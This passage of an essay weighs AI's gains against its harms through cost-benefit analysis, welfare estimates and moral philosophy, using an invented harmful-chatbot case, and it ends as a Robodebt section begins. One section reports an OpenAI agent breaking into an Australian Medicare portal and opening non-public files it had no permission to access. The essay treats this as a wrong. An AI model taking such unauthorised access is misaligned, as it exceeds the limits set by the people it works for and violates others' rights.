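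These weights are only an approximation for large losses. Each further dollar that a translator loses hurts more than the last, because she is already poorer. At η = 1, adding up the value of every lost dollar from $55,000 down to $25,000 gives 80,000 × ln(55,000/25,000), or about $63,100 per translator, so the weighted loss is $63.1 million rather than $60 million. This correction is small, but an analyst who calculated the weight from the translators' original income of $55,000 would get a weight of 1.45 and a net benefit of +$6.4 million, which reverses the result.

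The reference income matters less because it can't change the sign of the net benefit. At η = 1, halving it to $40,000 halves every weight, so the net benefit becomes −$5 million instead of −$10 million. Because the weighted total depends on this choice, it is no longer an amount of money that anyone could collect and share out.

Weights can also raise a technology's net benefit. Suppose the customers were recent immigrants who earned $20,000 a year and still valued the service at $50. At η = 1, their gain would be multiplied by four, and the weighted net benefit would be $140 million, seven times the unweighted figure.

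### Weights in official practice

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to analyze regulations. In November 2023, OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) replaced twenty-year-old guidance. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) explain in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the new version let agencies weight costs and benefits by income and recommended an η of 1.4. Agencies had to publish the unweighted estimates whether or not they used weights.

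Economists were divided over distributional weighting. A former Food and Drug Administration analyst who worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the government's *Federal Register* defends the practice in *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025). The analyst argues that a weighted dollar represents the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025), written by one of the experts OMB asked to review its draft, reports that most of the reviewers considered fundamental parts of the new approach to distribution ill-advised.

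A common objection is that weights can justify wasteful ways of helping people. With a weight of 2.46, a program that costs people on the reference income $2 for every dollar it delivers to translators would show a net benefit, even though sending the translators a check would presumably cost much less. This is a reason to send checks where a government is willing to, but it doesn't justify counting the translators' losses at face value when nobody intends to send any.

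The United States soon abandoned the new circular. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), signed on January 31, 2025, required OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February. The order does not mention weights. Its stated purpose was to reduce the cost of complying with regulations, and it required agencies to bring the total cost of that year's new rules, net of repeals, to significantly less than zero, a target that does not include benefits, weighted or unweighted.

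Britain still uses weights. The Treasury sets η at 1.3 and takes the national median income as the reference, after adjusting for household size and makeup. Civil servants who use weights must show the weighted and unweighted results side by side. But HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a value of 1.0 for essentially the same quantity, and cites other researchers' estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. All of these values are above 0.74, so the invented translation service would fail with any of them. A service could easily pass if the people who lost from it were only slightly poorer than its customers.

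### What Americans would accept to give up AI

Some economists have measured one part of this sum, the gain to users, for AI systems already in use. They estimate *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most that people would pay for something and what they do pay. Free chatbots barely appear in gross domestic product (GDP), which counts goods and services at their prices. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson put Americans' surplus from generative AI at about $97 billion in 2024. The main providers' American revenue from these tools was roughly $7 billion.

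In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) updated the estimate. In March 2026, they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share of people who accepted each amount to build a demand curve, from which they calculated that the average user would need $124.50. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year.

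The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* tracks the figure and estimates it at $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the growth in those months came from new users.

The valuations behind the average are very uneven. The median in March was only about $11.40, so half of users would have given up AI for a month for that much or less. At the other end, 12% refused even $500. The calculation counts each of their valuations as $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. Some of them may well depend on AI for their living and need far more than $500, in which case the estimate is too low. But the choice was hypothetical, so they lost no money by refusing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that any bias is probably similar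 in each wave of the survey, which makes the trend more reliable than the level.

The worry that rich people's preferences dominate the total seems less serious here than usual. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how often people used AI and for what, income did not significantly predict how much money they would need to give it up. The question was what payment people would accept, which isn't limited by how much money they have. But a poor person may still accept $50 because she needs it for groceries, so the problem remains.

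A harder problem is that each person imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A student might demand $200 to give it up because her classmates will go on using it for their essays and she doesn't want to fall behind. If the whole class gave it up, she might not mind. Adding up such answers therefore overstates what AI is worth to the students together. Economists call things whose value depends on being ahead of others *positional goods*. Febrizio and colleagues note that the 2023 American circular added them to its examples of how one person's consumption can harm others.

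Dependence also raises the measured benefit. Someone who can no longer write a report without a chatbot will want more money to give it up, which counts as a larger gain from AI in the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise among the effects they leave out.

The survey also excluded people who had never used generative AI, so it missed any translator who lost her clients and doesn't use the technology. Translators who do use it were asked only what their own access is worth. The $172 billion also leaves out the companies' profits and any changes in the rate of scientific discovery. It corresponds to the customers' $50 million in the translation example, before subtracting the translators' losses.

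The figure is therefore good evidence that many people get something they value from AI, but weak evidence about its net social benefit. Some of the omitted effects would increase the total, such as the benefit to a patient who has never used a chatbot but whose doctor used one to find the right diagnosis, so the omissions do not show that the net benefit is negative.

### Things without a price, and the distant future

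Some effects cannot be priced. The Treasury gives the example of national security, and AI's effect on whether people can still trust a photograph is another. Critics of cost-benefit analysis object that pricing such things misrepresents them, because people do not see them as tradable for money. A defender can reply that every decision involves such a trade anyway. A government that permits a technology despite its effect on trust has treated the benefits as worth more than the damage, whether or not it put a price on either.

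The Treasury's own, more modest approach is for civil servants to describe the unpriced effects next to the total. They can also work out a *switching value*, which is how large an effect would have to be to change the result. The unweighted net benefit of the translation service is $20 million a year. If the service also makes mistakes in medical leaflets that a human translator would have caught, that harm changes the result only if it is valued at more than $20 million a year, or $20 per customer. People can discuss whether the harm is anywhere near that large without agreeing on an exact price for each mistake. This answers the practical difficulty, but probably not the critic who thinks that some things should never be weighed against others.

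Effects in the distant future are even harder to estimate. For an ordinary project, an analyst can look at how similar projects turned out. The Treasury requires civil servants to use past forecasting errors to correct for *optimism bias*, the tendency to underestimate costs and delays and overestimate benefits. But there is no record of earlier technologies quite like advanced AI from which to calculate such a correction. The Treasury also warns that the usual ranges often miss rare but extreme outcomes, which are what many people disagree about in debates over AI.

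Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system brings benefits of $100 billion a year but carries an annual risk of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The expected net benefit is positive if the risk is below 1 in 1,000 and negative if it is above. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100 and someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 will reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about everything else. Measuring consumer surplus more carefully won't resolve their disagreement, but the calculation does make clear that it is about the size of the risk.

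Another difficulty is that the result depends on the discount rate. At the Treasury's rates, £1,000 of harm a century from now counts as about £51 today. At a constant 2%, the default rate in the 2023 American circular, it would count as about £138. Critics and supporters of AI can therefore change the apparent size of long-run risks by a factor of nearly three by choosing a different rate, without any new evidence about AI.

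Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, argue that competition has pushed people to adopt AI while weighing its costs and benefits less deliberately. They also think there is now no practical way to undo AI's spread. If they are right, a world without AI is no longer an option, but it is still the right comparison for judging whether AI has made the world better so far.

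Most of the remaining decisions are narrower, and cost-benefit analysis suits them better. The Treasury tells civil servants to use these totals only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective. For example, a hospital that needs to explain consent forms to patients who don't speak English could compare an AI interpreter with a human one and a telephone service, and check within a year or two how many patients had understood what they signed.

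## When may gains to some people outweigh losses to others?

A hospital that compares interpreters is choosing for the same patients either way. Most AI systems help some people and harm others, and moral philosophers have long disagreed about when a benefit to one person can justify a loss to another. Their main answers give different verdicts on this invented case:

*A chatbot saves each of its 10,000,000 users 20 minutes a week for a year. In the same year, it gives 50 of them false medical advice that leaves them severely and permanently disabled. It has no other effects. The company cannot fix the fault, so its only alternative is to withdraw the chatbot.*

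### Adding up gains and losses

Utilitarians would choose the option that gives people the most total well-being. Each user saves about 17 hours over the year, and together they save 173 million hours. Suppose each victim's disability is as bad as losing 50 years of life at 16 waking hours a day. That is 292,000 hours each, or 14.6 million hours for all 50 victims. An hour saved lets the user do something better than paperwork, but it doesn't add an hour to their life. The gains and losses balance if an hour saved is worth about five minutes of waking life. If it is worth more, a utilitarian will keep the chatbot.

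The best argument for this view is probably Harsanyi's. He imagined someone choosing between two societies, with an equal chance of being any member of the one she picks. He argued that a rational person would pick the society with the higher average well-being, which also has the higher total if both have the same number of people. She can't favor herself, because she doesn't know who she will be.

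In the hardest case for utilitarians, a doctor can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare each person in a crowd a mild headache. Utilitarianism implies that if the crowd is large enough, the headaches outweigh Ann's life. Some utilitarians accept this and say that people can't imagine how much pain a trillion headaches would be. Most other people think the doctor should save Ann however large the crowd is.

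In his 1991 lecture "Equality or Priority?", Derek Parfit described a different way of adding up gains and losses. On the *priority view*, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Economists' distributional weights count an equal sum of money for more when it goes to someone worse off, and the priority view extends this to equal improvements in well-being. If an hour saved is worth 15 minutes of life, the users' gain is about three times the victims' loss, so anyone who gives the victims' losses more than about three times the weight of the users' gains would withdraw the chatbot.

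The priority view explains why people want to help the worst off without implying that equality is good in itself. If equality were good in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would help nobody. But the priority view still allows enough headaches to outweigh Ann's life, because giving more weight to the worse off only increases the number of headaches needed. It also has a strange implication for a patient who might have either a severe or a mild form of a disease. It can favor a drug that helps only if she has the severe form over one that would do her more good on average, even though there is no other, worse-off person whose position could justify the choice.

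### One person's loss is not another's

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person may sensibly accept an hour at the dentist in exchange for years without toothache, because the same person gets both the pain and the benefit. Rawls thought utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person. But the 50 victims receive none of the hours that the other users save.

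Utilitarians can reply that they know people are separate, and that they add up benefits because each person matters. The objection is therefore more convincing if it comes with an alternative to adding. Rawls proposed that inequalities should benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. Harsanyi thought this gave absurd results. In his example, two patients have pneumonia, one of them is also dying of cancer, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. Rawls's principle seems to give the drug to the patient with cancer because he is worse off, although the other could live for decades if treated. Rawls answered that his principles were for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale choices like this one. So they don't directly settle whether to withdraw one chatbot, but they do bear on the health care and liability laws that the 50 victims will depend on.

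Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejected adding up gains and losses across people altogether. He imagined having a supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin to give everyone a 50% chance of survival, and he would do the same if it were fifty people against one.

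His argument starts from a version in which the drug belongs to David. If someone told David to give it up because five deaths are worse than one, Taurek thought David could fairly ask "Worse for whom?" None of the five would lose more by dying than David would. Taurek argued that if David does nothing wrong by keeping the drug, a third party who owns it does nothing wrong by giving it to him. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one such object, because together they are worth five times as much to him, but he cares about people because of what they themselves stand to lose. He likewise denied that many people's minor headaches add up to a migraine for anyone.

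*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) questioned Taurek's step from what David may do to what a third party may do. Suppose someone can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek held that the second stranger may save his own arm, and inferred that a third party may save it too. But the arm's owner would make a large sacrifice by saving the life instead, whereas the third party would lose nothing. This seems a good reason to treat them differently, so Taurek's argument from David's drug does not show that a stranger may ignore the numbers.

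On Taurek's view, the number of users gives the company no reason to keep the chatbot running. It doesn't follow that the company must withdraw it, because Taurek expressly declined to argue that a person must always prevent the larger individual loss. He was also writing about whom to rescue, while the company would be causing the disabilities itself.

### Justifying a choice to each person

T. M. Scanlon's theory, *contractualism*, does give a rule for choosing. It holds that an act is right only if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject allows it. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that people may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as what it would do to them, and not because it makes the total benefit smaller. Contractualists therefore compare objections one person at a time and let the strongest one decide.

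In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagined that equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and Jones's injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thought the station must rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as Jones's pain. The same reasoning seems to count against the chatbot, because 20 minutes a week matter less to any user than the use of his legs matters to a victim.

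Comparing objections one at a time works less well when many people face serious losses. Scanlon allowed numbers to break ties, so rescuers should save two people from drowning rather than one, because otherwise the second of the two could complain that his presence made no difference. But suppose rescuers can save either one person from death or a million people from permanent paralysis. Death is somewhat worse than paralysis, so there is no tie, and a strict contractualist has to save the one person.

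### Adding up only the serious claims

Defenders of *limited aggregation* think that people may add up smaller claims only if each is serious enough compared with the largest one. Frances Kamm's example is a choice between saving one person's life and saving another person's life while also curing a third person's sore throat. Kamm thought that curing a sore throat was not a good enough reason to deny the first person an equal chance of rescue. Saving the third person's leg might be a good enough reason.

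In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) defends a precise version. It explains why many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save that person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out the steps, which are roughly these:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
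2. Claims compete if nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

The third step includes Parfit's concern for the worse off. Voorhoeve later proposed a test for the fourth step in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017). A claim counts if an onlooker could sympathize with the claimant's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Most people could sympathize with a man who wanted to save his own legs rather than a stranger's life, but hardly with a chatbot user who wanted to keep her 17 hours a year rather than save a stranger's legs.

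So none of the 10,000,000 claims counts, and the company should withdraw the chatbot. But this conclusion depends on every user gaining the same small amount. Suppose the chatbot also gave 500 users correct advice that saved them from equally severe disabilities. Their claims would count in full, and they would outnumber the victims ten to one. An average gain of 20 minutes a week could hide cases like these, so a limited aggregationist needs to know how the benefits vary between users.

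The fourth step has the odd consequence that identical injuries can count in one group but not in another. Suppose that a sprained wrist is relevant to a broken arm but not to a death. A doctor can help either a group with one dying patient and a thousand sprained wrists, or a group with one broken arm and a thousand sprained wrists. The wrists in the first group count because the strongest competing claim is a broken arm, while those in the second group don't count because they compete with a death.

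Alastair Norcross's "Comparing Harms" (1997) raises a more practical problem. A lower national speed limit would save lives, and the main argument against it is that many people would arrive a little later, but hardly anyone thinks governments must impose it. So people who say small conveniences can never outweigh a life seem to contradict what they accept every day. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, or nearly 120 in every million, whereas the chatbot disables 5 in every million users.

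One reply is that driving is different because the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. Most drivers would rather accept a slightly higher risk of death than drive everywhere at 20 miles an hour. If that is why higher speed limits are acceptable, we can defend them without claiming that a million short delays outweigh one death. But this reply depends on each driver's prospects, not on what happens to the people who die.

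### A small risk for everyone, or fifty victims

Philosophers call judgments based on people's prospects *ex ante*, Latin for "from before", and judgments based on what finally happens to them *ex post*. Johann Frick argued in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) that contractualists should judge risky choices ex ante. Rüger describes his main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

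| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, but with one paralyzed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, but 1,000 children, whose names the doctors already know, die |

Vaccine 2 is hard to defend ex post, because some children will almost certainly die, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralyzed leg. Frick thought this reasoning was mistaken. Rüger illustrates Frick's argument with a single child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, her expected well-being is 8 with vaccine 1 and 9.99 with vaccine 2. Someone who cared only about her would choose vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, the doctors can tell each of them that they chose the vaccine with the best prospects for her. They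 could not say this to the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 was certain to fail. Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick's article.

The chatbot passes Frick's test if every user faces the same risk. A 5 in a million chance of losing 292,000 hours is an expected loss of about an hour and a half, while each user saves 17 hours. She comes out ahead if an hour saved is worth more than about five minutes of life. The utilitarian's threshold is the same, because when everyone has the same prospects, the total expected benefit is one person's expected benefit multiplied by the number of people. The chatbot fails if it is judged ex post, since it is practically certain to disable somebody.

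Rüger objects that the ex ante approach makes too much depend on ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, disfiguring the hostages inside and lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will save her. But if the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick would let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make this difference.

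The example is less decisive than Rüger suggests. If the hostages behind the opaque glass cared only about their own prospects, all 26 would ask the villain to shoot at the weak box, and anyone who refused would be overruling all of them. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* supports Frick's distinction on different grounds, defending priority for people who definitely exist and are in danger because only actual people can object to a principle.

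Rüger's worry about ignorance matters a great deal for AI companies, because they can often find out who is at risk. Suppose all 50 victims were among 10,000 users who had told the chatbot about a serious illness. Each of these users faced a risk of 1 in 200, or an expected loss of 1,460 hours for a gain of 17. Nobody could truthfully tell them that the chatbot was a good bet for them. According to Rüger, Frick would excuse doctors who didn't run a very expensive test to identify the children a vaccine would fail. A company that could find its high-risk users by searching its chat logs doesn't have that excuse.

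### People who never agreed

Now suppose the 50 victims had never used the chatbot, but were among 10,000,000 other people whose relatives passed its advice on to them. The gains and losses are the same size, so a utilitarian's verdict doesn't change. Neither does the verdict of the priority view, provided these victims are no worse off than the original ones. But the chatbot was not in the non-users' interest, because they got only the risk.

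Frick's test might still allow it. Each non-user can complain of an expected loss of an hour and a half. Each user has a larger complaint, because withdrawing the chatbot would take away 17 saved hours, which are worth more than four hours of life if each is worth 15 minutes. And if all of the world's eight billion people were equally likely to suffer one of the same 50 disabilities, each person's expected loss would be less than seven seconds. Each person's complaint therefore becomes weaker as a company spreads the same risk over more people, even though 50 people still end up disabled. This seems a serious problem for judging only ex ante.

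Someone who believes in moral rights would say that people have a claim not to suffer such injuries, whatever the total. Foot's example of killing a patient to make a life-saving serum relied on a similar idea. But a right against every risk, however small, would forbid driving and most other activities. A more plausible right would cover serious risks, and smaller ones that somebody imposes carelessly or without offering anything in return. The chatbot's non-users could invoke that right even though each faces only a tiny risk.

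Consent can waive a right, and users and non-users differ most in whether they have consented. A user who knows that the chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice, and who could easily manage without it, has accepted some of the risk. She has accepted much less if the company knew about the 50 cases and hid them in its terms of service, or if her employer made her use it. A non-user who got the advice from his sister has not accepted any of the risk.

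Whether the winners actually compensate the losers also matters, but the Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that they could. If a fair payment to each victim were $5 million, the company would need $250 million, or $25 a year from each user, which is less than $1.50 for each hour saved. If users wouldn't pay that much, they probably value the time less than the company claims. Actual payment would leave the victims much better off, but it wouldn't make every harm permissible, since that would let a rich enough company injure anyone it liked.

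The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns his furniture to stay alive. Most people think she acts rightly but still owes the owner for the furniture. Similarly, someone could think that a company was right to release a risky product and that it owes the product's victims a great deal.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September, he said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information at that stage (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). OpenAI had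 taken months to tell the government, which Albanese called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes his later judgment, from November, that the breach was "completely unacceptable" but also "minor in terms of direct implications". The total harm can't explain how he could believe both.

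Risk explains part of Albanese's objection. He added that a similar incident elsewhere might have more serious effects, and a utilitarian could condemn the breach for that reason. But he would probably still have objected if he had been certain that OpenAI's agents would never do anything worse. The government had closed some of those files to the public, and nobody had given the agent permission to open them. A man who picks his neighbor's lock and reads the letters on the desk has wronged the neighbor, even if he takes and damages nothing.

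The government's response also covers conduct that may not hurt anyone. According to Information Age, a planned regulator could penalize AI companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Utilitarians can support such rules because they may prevent later harm, but people who believe in rights have a more direct reason to support them.

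### Does everyone have a claim to benefit?

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that people can have a complaint when a powerful technology does nothing for them, even if they lose nothing. Its main thesis is that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, probably including AI. The paper contrasts two inventions. In the 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959, a Volvo engineer invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use it for free.

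They offer five arguments:

1. People have human rights to essentials such as health and education, and therefore to technology that they need to secure them.
2. Anyone who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to themselves ought to do it, and sharing an advanced technology is often such a case.
3. It is unfair that people's prospects depend so heavily on where they are born, and technology is a powerful way to reduce this unfairness. (A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country.)
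4. Technology companies build on knowledge that people have accumulated over centuries and on the work of people around the world today, so they owe something in return.
5. The global economy runs on coercive and often unjust rules, and those who gain from it or have the power to help should use technology to put this right.

The human rights argument seems the strongest, because people who disagree about aggregation can agree on it. If an AI system could diagnose tuberculosis in villages that have no doctor, a utilitarian would see a large benefit, and a contractualist would see that the patients have much stronger claims than anyone who would have to pay a little more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that the argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met, and that most ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary to meet those needs. They reply that a technology can be the best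 feasible way to secure a right even when it isn't the only way. That is reasonable, but whether a particular system is the best feasible way has to be shown case by case.

The weakest of these arguments is probably the part of the fourth about people's contributions today. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask whether fishers, young children and people on remote islands contribute to AI at all. Their main reply is that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best practical policy is to ensure that everyone benefits. But even if contributions are hard to trace, it doesn't follow that everyone made one. The argument could also justify very unequal shares. A chip designer would be owed far more than a fisher, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that major contributors may deserve larger returns.

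The second argument has a less obvious problem. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want it to appeal to people who find consequentialism too demanding, so they require only small sacrifices. But building advanced AI is very expensive. They answer that the cost is small relative to the enormous potential gains. By that measure, even giving up nearly everything counts as a small sacrifice when the gain is large enough, so the principle is again as demanding as the one those people reject.

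Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't claim that any one argument is decisive, and the arguments mostly have different weaknesses. Together, the five make a good case that poor people have a claim to share in AI's benefits, although they leave open how large the share should be. The arguments don't show that benefits to some people justify harming others. Giving the chatbot to another ten million people in poor countries would do nothing for the 50 victims. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also mention, but don't develop, the argument that developers may owe something to people they expose to risk. That would apply to the relatives who never used the chatbot.

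### Trade-offs above a floor

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Keyun Ruan (2026), of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, proposes a compromise called "constrained pluralism". It lets people trade one benefit against another only above agreed minimum levels, or floors. The floors cover people's control over their own lives, the treatment of minorities, the environment, and basic needs such as health. An AI system is "net-positive" only if it does more good than harm compared with a credible alternative, breaches no floor, and leaves no group with severe or irreversible harm that the total hides.

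The chatbot may meet the first condition, but it fails the second because it leaves 50 people below any plausible floor for health. This result matches what many people feel about the case. A regulator can also check for people below the floor without first deciding what an hour of saved time is worth.

But if a floor rules out any system that ever leaves someone severely disabled, it rules out ambulances. If it rules out only risks above a certain level, somebody has to choose the level, and a risk of 5 in a million might be acceptable. Floors can also conflict. If withdrawing a medical chatbot would leave 500 people disabled whom it would have helped, both options put people below the floor, and the number of people affected seems to matter again. Ruan allows a floor to be either a veto or just a steep penalty, but a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty, while a veto stops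 the project however large the gains are. Ruan says that the choice of floors needs democratic and other public justification, which seems right but leaves the hardest decisions unmade.

### What Altman would have to show

Altman thinks the world should accept some bad things for the sake of AI's benefits. Whether he is right depends on different facts for different people:

| Someone who accepts | Would need to know |
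|---|---|
| The utilitarian sum | How much good and harm AI does in total, compared with AI under the stricter rules that Altman opposes |
| The priority view | The same, and how well off the people it helps and harms are |
| Taurek's view | What each person stands to gain or lose, with no weight on how many there are |
| Scanlon's view, judged ex post | The worst thing that will happen to any one person, and whether preventing it would cost someone else as much |
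| Frick's view, judged ex ante | Each person's own risks and likely benefits, including those of people who never use AI |
| Limited aggregation | How many people gain something comparable to the worst losses |
| Constrained pluralism | Where the floors are, who agreed to them and whether anyone will fall below them |
| Moral rights | Whether the people at risk consented, and who will compensate them |

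Altman's prediction that people will do orders of magnitude more good than bad with AI is about the total, so it matters most to utilitarians. He could persuade more people who hold the other views by showing that AI gives many people something as important as what its victims lose. On most of these views, a thousand patients surviving because of AI diagnoses would support his case more than a billion people writing emails slightly faster. His critics have to meet the same standard when they argue for stricter rules, because those rules might prevent some of the diagnoses.

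Altman sets his own limit by ruling out catastrophic risks, but most of the harm from scams and hacks falls far short of catastrophe. He also appeals to people's freedom to use AI as they choose. That is a good reason to let a woman take risks with her own savings, but a much weaker reason to let a stranger use AI to steal them.

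## What does it take to judge an AI system by its concrete effects?

Almost every theory about weighing gains against losses depends on facts about particular people. An account of a single system's concrete effects can supply those facts, which a total for AI as a whole leaves out.

For the hospital that is considering an AI interpreter, the procedure has six steps:

1. Name the system and its use. "AI in medicine" is too broad to check, but "an AI interpreter that explains consent forms to surgical patients" is not.
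2. List everyone it affects, including people who never use it, such as the human interpreters who may lose work.
3. Fix the comparison. At noon the alternative may be a professional interpreter on the telephone, and at 3 a.m. it may be the patient's teenage son.
4. Measure the effect on each group, for example by asking patients afterwards what they agreed to.
5. Report the groups separately.
6. Decide with the people affected, while they can still change the plan or stop it.

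An invented example shows why the fifth step matters. Of 1,000 patients, 900 speak Spanish and 100 speak Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. With telephone interpreters, 80% of each group understand their forms. With the AI, 90% of the Spanish speakers do, but only 50% of the Tigrinya speakers. The overall share rises from 80% to 86%, so a hospital that looked only at the average would switch, even though 30 more Tigrinya speakers would then go into surgery without understanding what they had signed.

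In *'AI for Social Good,' is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet criticize the whole "AI for good" movement. They cite a count of 214 initiatives for responsible or socially beneficial AI, and object that most treat the field as one thing although AI systems affect different groups very differently. Their main example is automated welfare. In India, a man starved to death because of a technical problem with the identity card that entitled him to food. When an automated system wrongly stops someone's benefits, people with time, money and education can fight the decision, while others go without. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet therefore want developers to work on a small scale, consult the community, and examine the effect on disadvantaged people before anyone calls a project good.

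They also claim that most digital welfare projects do harm, mainly to minorities and vulnerable people. They support this with reports and individual cases but give no count of projects, so the claim needs the same kind of evidence that they ask of the movement's supporters.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) give outside assessors a rubric for grading an AI system and interview questions for everyone from the organization's leaders to the communities the system affects. They tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They did not test whether organizations that score well on the process treat people better.

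### What counts as a benefit

Measuring an effect also requires a standard for what makes someone better off. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, take theirs from the *capability approach* of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's lives by what they are able to do and be. Resources alone are a poor guide, because a library is no use to someone who can't read or can't get there. London and Heidari write this as

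b = f(x; s, c)

where x is a person's resources, s is the society she lives in, c is her own characteristics, such as strong legs or literacy, and b is what she manages to do and be. They then define three sets:

- Q, her *freedom*, contains every b within her reach.
- Q*, her *real freedom*, contains only those that keep her above a minimum level of basic capabilities such as health and control over her surroundings.
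- M contains the best lives she can reach, judged by her own considered values.

A system that only improves Q gives her a *weak* benefit. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that saves her from picking up her phone to play music. A *meaningful* benefit improves Q* or M. Announcements from Waymo, the driverless taxi company that shares a parent with Google, seem to contain both kinds. A Nashville teenager enjoyed playing his music as loud as he wanted with nobody else in the car. The National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcomed the service in Houston because blind riders could travel more independently with their guide dogs. (Waymo picks its own testimonials, so these say nothing about how common each benefit is.)

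The definitions also set two conditions that any morally permissible use of AI must meet. It must not empty anyone's Q*, which would leave that person with no way to live above the minimum. It must also leave each person still able to reach, for every life in M, a life at least as good by her own values.

The first condition is a plausible minimum, but the second seems far too strict. If a cheap AI service ends the career of a literary translator who loved her work, she may have no equally good life open to her, and the condition would forbid the service however many readers gained from it. It would also have forbidden digital cameras to protect people who loved developing film. London and Heidari's definitions of benefit are therefore more useful than their conditions for permissibility.

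Before asking whether a benefit is meaningful, an assessor should check that the system works. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that policymakers and critics too often assume it does and go straight to questions of ethics. Their first example is Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy after an algorithm in Michigan wrongly flagged him for unemployment benefit fraud, one of more than 20,000 such errors. London and Heidari point out that a system like this can still earn money for the company that sells it. So sales don't prove that it has benefited anyone else.

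### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. In 2015, its government set out to recover more money from people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. In that year's budget, it estimated that the package of measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years. Officials had previously investigated suspicious cases by hand, often by contacting employers. The new scheme, which became known as Robodebt, automated most of this work and left recipients to prove they owed nothing.

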